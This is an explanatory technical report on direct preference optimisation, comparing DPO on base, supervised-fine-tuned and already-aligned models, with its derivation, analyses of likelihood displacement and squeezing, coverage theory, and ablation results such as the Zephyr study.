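# Direct preference optimisation on base models and on already-aligned models: performance, safety and compute cost

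## Base models, aligned models and the training steps between them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two answers, one marked as better, and the training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Developers use DPO late in a chatbot's training to improve how it follows instructions and to shape which requests it declines. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI and Anthropic had used for their early assistants.

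DPO changes a model that already exists, so someone has to choose which model to start from. It may be a model that has only ever learned to predict text, one that has also learned to follow instructions, or a finished chat model with safety training already in it. Three questions follow from that choice:

- Does the starting point change how good the result is?
- What happens to safety and to helpfulness during the training, particularly in a model that already refuses harmful requests?
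- How much computing does DPO need, compared with the reinforcement learning it replaces?

### One prompt, three kinds of model

A base model has only been through pre-training, in which its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The RLHF Book's slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, call the result "a glorified autocomplete model". In their example, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B received the opening words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It answered with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

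The three kinds of model would respond differently to a user who types "How do I get into a house without the key?"

- A base model may carry on as a web page would. It might add "I've been locked out since noon and my landlord won't pick up", and then a few replies from imaginary forum members.
- A model that has had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) answers the question. It might list several ways in, from trying the back windows to picking the lock.
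- An already-aligned model also answers, but it would probably suggest a landlord or a locksmith first, and might ask whose house it is before explaining how to pick a lock.

These are tendencies, and the categories overlap. An SFT model will refuse some requests if its training examples included refusals. Recent base models can also behave more like assistants than older ones did. The RLHF Book slides attribute this to better mixtures of training data and to "midtraining", an extra stage that some developers add towards the end of pre-training.

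### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. As in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of good replies to requests. The model learns to follow the format of a conversation and respond with answers.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of the behaviour OpenAI wanted (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the whole InstructGPT procedure used less than 2% of the computing and data that pre-training took. OpenAI thought such training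 mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Developers can use either method for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so a compute figure for any of these is hard to interpret without knowing which method was used.

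### Preference pairs

A demonstration gives the model one good answer, but doesn't show which features of that answer matter or what a slightly worse answer would look like. A preference pair provides some of this information by giving a prompt with two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, gives an example about helpfulness. A user asks for a two-sentence explanation of gradient descent. One answer keeps to two sentences and the other is a page-long derivation. Both are correct, but the short one is marked as chosen, so the pair carries information about length that neither answer would carry alone.

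In an invented example of a harmlessness pair, a user asks for a text message, written as if from a bank, that will get an elderly relative to reveal a PIN. The chosen answer is a refusal with an offer to explain how to spot such messages, and the rejected answer contains the requested message.

Developers often collect comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the company's earlier practice. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in one task, and in another they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and then compared the answers. The mix of comparisons matters because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever a user asks for something harmful. Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem with InstructGPT and had their contractors prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness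 when judging the final models. They left the harder design decisions to later work.

If the chosen answer in a preference pair is shorter, friendlier and more accurate than the rejected one, the data also do not show which difference led to the preference. Raschka therefore recommends pairs that isolate one quality and have a plausible rejected answer. A competent model learns very little from a comparison between a good answer and gibberish, although such pairs are easy to label.

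### RLHF in three steps

RLHF uses the same sort of comparisons but takes a longer route. In the InstructGPT version, which much later work follows, the steps are:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The developers train the base model on demonstrations, as above.
2. Reward modelling. The model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time, over about 33,000 prompts. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score.
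3. Reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for drifting away from the SFT model limits how far the training can exploit errors in the reward model.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved model each time.

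The usual algorithm for the third step was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which keeps each update small. PPO trains an additional network, called a value network or critic, to estimate the expected reward, and then compares each answer's actual reward with that estimate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the critic adds to the computing and memory PPO needs. A typical PPO run therefore involves four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does not use a critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

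### What DPO replaces

DPO keeps the supervised step and the preference pairs but replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single round of training on the pairs, which runs much like supervised fine-tuning. For each pair, DPO computes the probability of both answers under the model being trained and under a frozen reference model, then adjusts the first model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The formula for that adjustment comes from solving the RLHF problem analytically. Training involves only these two networks and does not require the model to generate answers.

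The reference model is normally the SFT model. When no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues train a model on the chosen answers alone and use that as the reference. The original recipe therefore includes a supervised step in both cases and does not apply DPO directly to a raw base model.

Raschka gives practical reasons for the usual order, in which SFT comes before preference training. An SFT model already follows the chat format, so the preference data need not be used to correct elementary failures. It can also write plausible candidate answers for people to compare, and it is a sensible reference model because its behaviour is worth keeping. He adds that not every preference method mathematically requires SFT first, so the order can be tested by experiment.

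Developers also choose where the answers come from. On-policy data is sampled from the model about to be trained, while off-policy data comes from elsewhere, usually from other models. Rafailov and colleagues' procedure starts with answers from the reference model, but they expected developers to reuse public collections of preference pairs, and many have.

DPO and the many methods related to it, including IPO, KTO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO, can be called "direct preference methods" because they train on preference data without reinforcement learning. They differ in their formulas and sometimes in what they require. For example, SimPO needs no reference model, and KTO can learn from single answers marked good or bad.

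### From InstructGPT to the first open DPO models

OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022 and made it the default model on its paid service. In April, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's version, which the company updated weekly with new human feedback. Few outside groups could match either company's staff and computing power.

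The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, with experiments on models of up to six billion parameters. In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to build open copies of the RLHF pipeline, and that most models described as "aligned" had only had SFT. By his account, it took people until about the autumn to find the right data and settings for DPO. Hugging Face's Zephyr-Beta and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 then showed that the method worked on open chat models, and many variants followed in 2024. Lambert now treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers that developers use within a process of many rounds of feedback and training.

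### What "Base" and "Instruct" mean in research papers

In tables of DPO results, a column headed "Base" usually does not report on base models in the sense given above.

The convention owes much to Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), who tested their method and its rivals in two setups in *SimPO*. For the "Base" setup, they first gave a base model, either Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on UltraChat-200k, a public set of conversations. They then applied DPO or another preference method to the resulting SFT model, using UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs.

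For the "Instruct" setup, Meng and colleagues took chat models that Meta and Mistral had already released without disclosing how they were trained. A footnote says it is unclear whether the models had undergone SFT alone or the full RLHF process, and that the paper calls them "SFT models" for simplicity. Later papers have kept this label. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, use the same two setups, and their results table lists the scores of released Llama and Gemma chat models in a row marked "SFT". Even the DPO paper uses the phrase "base reference policy" for the SFT model.

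The "Base" and "Instruct" columns of Meng and colleagues differ in the source of the preference data as well as in the starting model, so a gap between them cannot be attributed to the starting model alone. The Base setup used off-policy preference pairs, meaning that the model being trained did not write the answers. In the Instruct setup, the chat model wrote five answers to each prompt, a separate scoring model rated them, and the best and worst became the pair.

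It helps to keep three starting points apart, whatever a paper calls them:

| Starting point | Training before DPO | Common labels in papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | Pre-training only | "Pre-trained", sometimes "base" | Llama-3-8B |
| SFT model | Pre-training, then SFT | "Base" setup, "SFT" | Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat-200k |
| Already-aligned model | Pre-training, then instruction training that also aimed at helpful and safe behaviour | "Instruct" setup, sometimes "SFT" | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

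"Instruction-tuned model" is the wider term for any released chat model that follows instructions. Some have had little safety training, so not every "Instruct" model is already aligned.

### How researchers score the results

For general chat quality, most studies use another language model as the judge:

- AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer to each one with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo itself. The result is a win rate. AI judges tend to favour long answers, so many papers report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this.
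- MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 (or GPT-4 Turbo) grades each answer from 1 to 10.

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems. Each has one numerical answer, so a program can mark it without a judge. Researchers use it to check whether preference training has damaged a model's reasoning while improving the style of its answers.

Safety measures are more varied. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines to answer. Toxicity scores measure how offensive a model's text is. Researchers typically prompt the model with text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset and score its continuations with Perspective API, an automatic classifier.

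The two can differ. A raw base model that responds to a harmful request with rambling text has not refused it, but it may not have helped either. A model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless, so the more careful studies also count refusals of harmless prompts.

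## What the mathematics says about the starting model

The DPO loss is derived from the objective that RLHF optimises, which includes the starting model as the reference. The theory therefore predicts some differences between starting from a base model, an SFT model and an already-aligned model, but several of these predictions depend on assumptions that real training does not meet.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

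Take a single prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that the frozen reference model gives to an answer y, and p(y) the probability that the model in training gives to it. RLHF looks for the p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(p, q)

Both terms are averages over answers sampled from p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p(y)/q(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as p moves probability onto answers that are rare under q. Beta (β) sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. The penalty limits how far the model can exploit the reward model's errors. It also helps keep the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

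The DPO loss follows in five steps:

1. Solve for the best p. The solution is p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Here r(y) is the reward, and Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between p and this formula, so it peaks when the two coincide.)
2. Rearrange the solution to give the reward: r(y) = β × ln(p(y)/q(y)) + β × ln Z.
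3. Bring in the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Substitute the reward from step 2. Both answers share the same Z, so it cancels. This is what makes the method practical, because nobody can add up a sum over every text a model might write.
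5. Choose the p that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The loss for one preference pair is then:

−ln σ( β × ln[p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β × ln[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] )

An answer's log-ratio is ln(p/q), and beta times the log-ratio is its "implicit reward". The margin is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that an implicit reward of this form can represent any reward function the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle dropping the separate reward model loses nothing.

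### The gradient and a worked pair

Each training step changes the model's weights in proportion to:

β × σ(−margin) × [∇ ln p(chosen) − ∇ ln p(rejected)]

∇ ln p(y) is the change in the model's weights that raises ln p(y) fastest. The bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−margin) is close to 1 when the implicit rewards strongly favour the rejected answer and close to 0 when they strongly favour the chosen one. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model could degenerate.

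Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that, part-way through training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer −3. The chosen answer is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The formulas give:

- a margin of 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5
- a predicted 62% chance that people prefer the chosen answer, since σ(0.5) = 0.622
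- a loss of −ln 0.622, or about 0.474
- a weight of σ(−0.5), or about 0.378, on the next update from this pair.

Before the first training step, the model is an exact copy of the reference. Both log-ratios are therefore zero, and the loss is −ln σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. This value is the same for base models and already-aligned models, so the initial loss does not measure the quality of either. A lower final loss does not show that one model writes better answers than another, because each loss measures change from that model's own reference.

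Beta also affects how far the model can move before the updates fade. For the weight to drop to 0.1, the margin has to reach about 2.2. This takes a gap between the two log-ratios of 22 with a beta of 0.1, or 4.4 with a beta of 0.5.

### What the reference contributes

In the solution at step 1, the reward multiplies the probability that the reference model already gives an answer. An answer that is very rare under the reference model needs a very large multiplier to become common.

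For example, suppose that answers in one style (say, polite refusals of a harmful request) earn a reward one point higher than all other answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would then prefer that style in about 73% of comparisons. With a beta of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the style by exp(10), or about 22,000. With a beta of 0.05 the multiplier is exp(20), or about 485 million. The style's share of answers at the optimum is:

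| Probability of the style under the reference | At the optimum, beta 0.1 | At the optimum, beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | about 2% | about 99.8% |
| 0.001 | about 96% | above 99.9% |
| 0.2 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The preferences are the same in every row, but with a beta of 0.1 they have almost no effect in the first row and decide the outcome in the last. This is a theoretical reason to do supervised fine-tuning before DPO, since fine-tuning can move a wanted style from the first row towards the last. Judging by the table, lowering beta could also help a base model, and researchers who skip the supervised stage have tried it.

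A low beta also does less to preserve what the reference model did well, which matters more when that model is already aligned. Suppose an aligned model refuses a kind of harmful request 99% of the time, but the preference data favour compliance by one point. At the optimum with a beta of 0.1, the trained model would refuse less than 0.5% of the time. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers commonly set beta between 0.03 and 0.1. In that range, the reference term does little to protect existing safety behaviour from data that consistently oppose it.

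The percentages in the table are calculated for unlimited comparisons, a model that can represent any output distribution, and training that runs to completion. Real runs have a fixed set of pairs and often stop after one or two passes over them, so the table is a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

### Why a chosen answer can become less probable

The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios. In the worked pair, these were +2 and −3. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 have the same difference, so they produce the same margin and the same loss of 0.474, even though the chosen answer has fallen to 37% of its original probability and the rejected one to about 0.25%.

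This freedom does no harm in the idealised theory. If the data compared every possible answer to a prompt, those comparisons would determine each answer's probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. A real dataset has only a handful of answers per prompt, and the loss does not directly constrain the probabilities of the others. Training can therefore lower the probability of both answers in a pair and raise that of text nobody has rated.

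During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen answers often falls even as the loss goes down. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for instance a paraphrase, and catastrophic when those answers are much worse.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that DPO must lower the likelihood of the chosen answers, because their average log-ratio is tied to a KL divergence, which is never negative. Suppose that the chosen answers look like a random sample from the reference model. The average of ln(p/q) over such a sample is minus a KL divergence, so any change to the model makes the sample less probable on average.

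The weak point of this argument is its supposition. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue that it is more realistic to assume the reference model generated both answers in each pair. The chosen answers would then be selected from that model's better answers, so their probability need not fall. The original argument fits best where developers have just fine-tuned the starting model on the chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues do when they have no SFT model.

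Skipping supervised fine-tuning does not remove the problem, though. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models that had not been through it.

### Pairs of similar answers

To find out what causes displacement, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it agreed. After a brief supervised stage, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this for ten prompts.

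Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced its probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point. Some of the tokens that gained probability were forms of "Yes". Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced its probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

To produce a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers (the hidden embedding) and compares it with another list for each token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable the token. Training on a preference pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list, so whatever the two lists have in common cancels out.

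An invented example with two numbers per token shows the effect. Let the first number stand for agreement and the second for some unrelated quality:

- "No" is (−1, 0.5).
- "Never" is (−1.5, −0.5).
- "Yes" is (1, 0.5).

The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0.5, 1). A step in that direction changes each token's score by the dot product of its vector with (0.5, 1), which is −1.25 for "Never", 0 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "Yes" therefore gains the most, although it appears in neither answer and means the opposite of the chosen answer, "No".

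For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). They sum the hidden embeddings across each answer, take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. A high score means that the network represents the two answers in similar ways, whether or not they share words.

The derivation simplifies heavily, treating the hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely and assuming infinitely small training steps. The CHES score still predicted what happened in real models. Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from public datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The higher the scores in a group, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, and in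 the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls.

The starting model matters here because it often generates the preference pairs. An already-aligned model given the same harmful prompt twice will often refuse both times, producing a pair of similar responses. Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates dropped after DPO on such data.

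### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a different explanation for falling probabilities, based on how probable the rejected answer was initially.

Language models turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. When training lowers one token's score, it raises the scores of the other tokens, each in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of these therefore gets the largest increase. If the rejected token was already improbable, lowering its score frees almost no probability, so the most probable token's gain has to come from the remaining tokens.

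The table shows the effect of one such push on a model with four possible tokens. In one case the rejected token is D, which the model almost never produces, and in the other it is A, the most likely token.

| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing against D reduces the probability of B and C by about a third, although neither was rejected. When the push is against A, every alternative becomes more probable, which is the desired effect.

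Ren and Sutherland call this squeezing. For a simple classifier, they prove that the rejected option loses probability and that whichever other option was most probable beforehand gains probability. They also say that squeezing tends to get worse when the rejected answer is less probable and when the model's probability is already concentrated on a few options, though they do not guarantee this. They say such concentration is common in pre-trained models.

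Training also pushes up the chosen answer, which the table leaves out. If both answers were single tokens following the same prompt, and each token's score could move independently, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel and the chosen token would gain probability. Real answers diverge after a few words. From then on, training pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in a context that the chosen answer does not share, so the side effects no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined process is more complicated than the case their proof covers.

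Their measurements fit the account, however. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer, including paraphrases of both the chosen and rejected ones. All of these became less likely during DPO, while the log-probability of the text made by taking the model's top choice at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Text made this way is not necessarily a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

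### Why off-policy pairs make it worse

The model in training may assign a low probability to both answers in an off-policy pair, because it wrote neither. The rejected answer is then likely to be in the same position as token D. If the model wrote the answers itself, the rejected one is likely to have a higher probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers this as a reason why on-policy DPO often does better than off-policy DPO.

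*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses. It gave responses a starting probability of 0.12 to imitate on-policy data and 0.02 to imitate off-policy data. When both the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability moved to responses outside the data.

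Yan and colleagues also calculate that the gradient on the rejected answer's probability is larger than the gradient on the chosen answer's by a factor equal to the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, its gradient becomes very large and the chosen answer's vanishes. Part of this contrast comes from measuring the gradients on probabilities. On log-probabilities, as in the gradient given earlier, the two are always equal in size. On either scale, the gradient that raises the chosen answer's probability shrinks as the margin widens, even if the chosen answer has been losing probability.

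The harmful push can also continue when the loss is small. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that squeezing occurs with "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already rates as clearly worse. The loss on such a pair is small, but the rejected answer's contribution to the gradient can remain disproportionately large.

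According to the squeezing account, supervised fine-tuning before DPO has two opposite effects. It can make chat-style answers more probable, which brings off-policy pairs closer to what the model would write. But Ren and Sutherland also found that the probability of the chosen answers fell further during DPO after longer supervised fine-tuning.

They tried to get the benefit without the harm by including the rejected answers in the supervised stage, so that these answers were no longer improbable when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than a conventionally trained one, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After both models had been through four passes of the same DPO training, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Its advantage had narrowed by the sixth pass under both judges.

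*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the push against rejected answers grows fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply. To counter this, it changes the optimiser to penalise steep curvature and leaves the data unchanged.

The push against rejected answers can also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that this push had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on prompts like those in the training data, but that later in training it shaped behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. The paper suggests that the push may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning.

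### Coverage: which answers the data must include

Displacement and squeezing describe what happens during training. Song and colleagues ask what the data must contain for DPO to end up close to the best possible model. Their result depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference model gives to the answers that matter. They assume that the reference model also generated the preference data.

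They distinguish two conditions:

- **Global coverage.** No model, however strange, gives any answer more than C times the probability that the reference gives it. In effect, the reference must give every possible answer a reasonable chance.
- **Local coverage.** The same limit applies, but only to models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF, in which the model generates fresh answers during training.

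The proof for DPO uses three answers, the third of which can be anything the reference model never gives. Suppose that the reference gives each of the first two answers 50% of the time, and that people like them equally. The ideal model is then identical to the reference. Now suppose that the trained model's implicit rewards for the first two answers are both too low by 0.05. With a beta of 0.1, this small error cuts the probability of each to about 30%, and the remaining 39% goes to the third answer. Because the two errors are equal, the margin between the first two answers is still zero, and the DPO loss is exactly what it would be for the ideal model.

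RLHF would penalise this, because it computes the KL penalty on samples from the model in training. The third answer would receive an unlimited penalty as soon as it was sampled. DPO's loss is derived from the same KL-penalised objective, but it is computed only on answers in the dataset.

For both DPO and RLHF, Song and colleagues bound the shortfall from the best possible model by a coverage constant times the square root of the reward error. DPO's bound uses the global constant, and RLHF's uses the local one, which is never larger and may be much smaller. This contradicts the common claim that the two methods are equivalent, which holds only if the implicit reward is right for every possible answer. Song and colleagues consider that condition unrealistic. Finite data can at best ensure a small average error on the kind of answers the data contain.

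The separation between the two methods has its own idealisations:

- A softmax model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Outright failure of coverage becomes a very large constant, and the guarantee becomes weak without disappearing.
- The proof shows that a bad model can satisfy DPO's conditions. It does not show that ordinary training would arrive at one.
- The result for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores stay within limits. Song and colleagues justify this by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, but it is an advantage that DPO does not get in the comparison.
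- The local constant can itself be very large, because a model can stay within a modest KL divergence and still make some rare answers far more probable.

Song and colleagues tested the argument with a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers to ordinary DPO and needs no new preference labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and DPO won 44.4%. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference, with a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO. These results support the view that missing online samples are part of DPO's problem. But HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, and Song and colleagues accept that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online RLHF.

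The coverage argument supports choosing a starting model that already assigns a fair probability to good answers. The style table leads to the same conclusion, but the coverage argument does not assume perfect training. It also implies that a weak starting model should handicap DPO more than online RLHF.

### Good answers that are missing from the data

The results differ on whether DPO can make a good answer more likely when that answer is in none of the preference pairs. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that it cannot, because an answer outside the data receives no gradient and its probability stays the same. Song and colleagues show that it sometimes can.

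In one simulation, 100 answers shared 16 features, and the preference pairs covered only 50 of the answers. The best answer was among the other 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the answers that people had preferred less probable and the unseen best answer more probable. The fall in the preferred answers' probability was a sign of success in this case, because training had identified which features people liked and the best answer had the most of them.

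Song and colleagues then removed the shared features, so that data on one answer gave no information about any other. DPO again moved probability to unseen answers, but regardless of their quality. Pan and colleagues' theorem leaves out such spillover, so it cannot hold literally for a neural network, in which all answers depend on the same weights. It is better read as a warning that any gain for a missing answer is indirect. Whether good or bad answers gain depends on which answers the network has already learned to treat as similar, and pre-training and supervised fine-tuning determine much of that.

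Pan and colleagues also have a result that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. If chosen and rejected answers come from two independent distributions, the model that minimises the DPO loss is the reference model multiplied by a ratio raised to the power 1/β. The ratio is an answer's frequency among the chosen answers divided by its frequency among the rejected ones. With a β of 0.1 the power is 10, so an answer that is twice as frequent among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones gets a multiplier of 1,024.

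From this they argue that the quality of the chosen answers largely limits how well DPO can perform. Their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter SFT model support this. When they always used the worst available answer as the rejected one, improving the chosen answer in steps raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. The rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% when they always used the best answer as the chosen one and varied the rejected answer.

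If the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the trained model can become, the same dataset helps a stronger starting model less. Chosen answers that are much better than an SFT model's own may be no better than those an already-aligned model writes, and training on these pairs could then make the aligned model worse.

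## Experiments that remove supervised fine-tuning before DPO

There are theoretical reasons to run SFT before DPO, but they don't establish how much SFT a base model needs. Researchers can test this directly by giving copies of one base model different amounts of SFT, then running the same DPO on each. Many studies don't vary the amount of SFT. For example, *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, applied DPO only to models that had already been through SFT.

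### The Zephyr ablation

An ablation removes one part of a procedure to find out what that part contributes. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran an early one on Mistral-7B, the base model behind Hugging Face's Zephyr. They used about 200,000 UltraChat conversations for SFT. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had rated. Each stage lasted one epoch, or one pass through the data.

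| Training given to Mistral-7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

The win rates come from the first version of AlpacaEval, which compares each model's outputs with those of text-davinci-003, an older and weaker OpenAI model. They are therefore much higher than the AlpacaEval 2 figures in later papers.

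The DPO-only model did far worse than the other three. Tunstall and colleagues concluded that without SFT, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback". Their results don't fully support that claim, because the paper reports no scores for Mistral-7B before fine-tuning. DPO may have improved the base model but still left it far behind the other three.

The sample answers suggest a more specific problem, which Tunstall and colleagues describe as a struggle to learn the chat template, the fixed layout that separates one speaker's turn from the next. Given an MT-Bench question about your position in a race after you overtake the second person, the DPO-only model gave the same correct answer as the model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It then failed to stop and repeatedly printed the markers that open the system's, user's and assistant's turns. In this example at least,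 cutting the text off at the first marker would have left a good answer.

Extra SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both the MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores, so the benefit of DPO after SFT did not come simply from showing the model better answers. DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench, but its gain of 0.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval is well within the uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each AlpacaEval score. The final Zephyr model, which had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, reached 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.6% on AlpacaEval.

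When SFT lasted longer than one epoch, further DPO training made the model worse. This fits Ren and Sutherland's finding that chosen answers lose more probability during DPO after longer SFT.

The experiments updated all of the model's weights and typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. One weakness of the design as a test of SFT is that the models differed in the amount of training as well as its kind. The model given both SFT and DPO was trained on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, while the DPO-only model was trained on UltraFeedback alone.

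### Dividing a fixed number of examples

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) addressed this problem by fixing the total number of training examples and varying the split between SFT demonstrations and preference pairs. For instance, with a budget of 10,000 examples and an SFT share of 25%, a model would train on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. They tested SFT shares of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, for a total of more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

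The main experiments used the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and further runs used smaller models from the same families, down to 1 billion parameters. Raghavendra and colleagues trained for one task at a time:

- **Summarisation.** The model condenses Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compares each summary with a reference summary.
- **Helpfulness.** GPT-4o compares the model's answers with reference answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.
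- **Instruction following.** The IFEval benchmark measures how accurately the model carries out the instructions in a prompt.
- **Grade-school maths.** The measure is the share of correct answers on the GSM8K test set.

No prompt appeared in both stages, because early experiments showed that reusing prompts reduced the gains. For each task, the two kinds of data were either both written by people or both synthetic.

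With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With more examples, models generally did better as the share of preference data rose, as long as some SFT data remained. The split between SFT and preference data could matter more than the total number of examples. On summarisation, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with an SFT share of 25% did about as well as 20,000 examples with a share of 75%. The pattern was similar when Raghavendra and colleagues replaced DPO with KTO, so it doesn't depend on the exact DPO loss. On maths, though, even the best split gave only a modest improvement over SFT alone.

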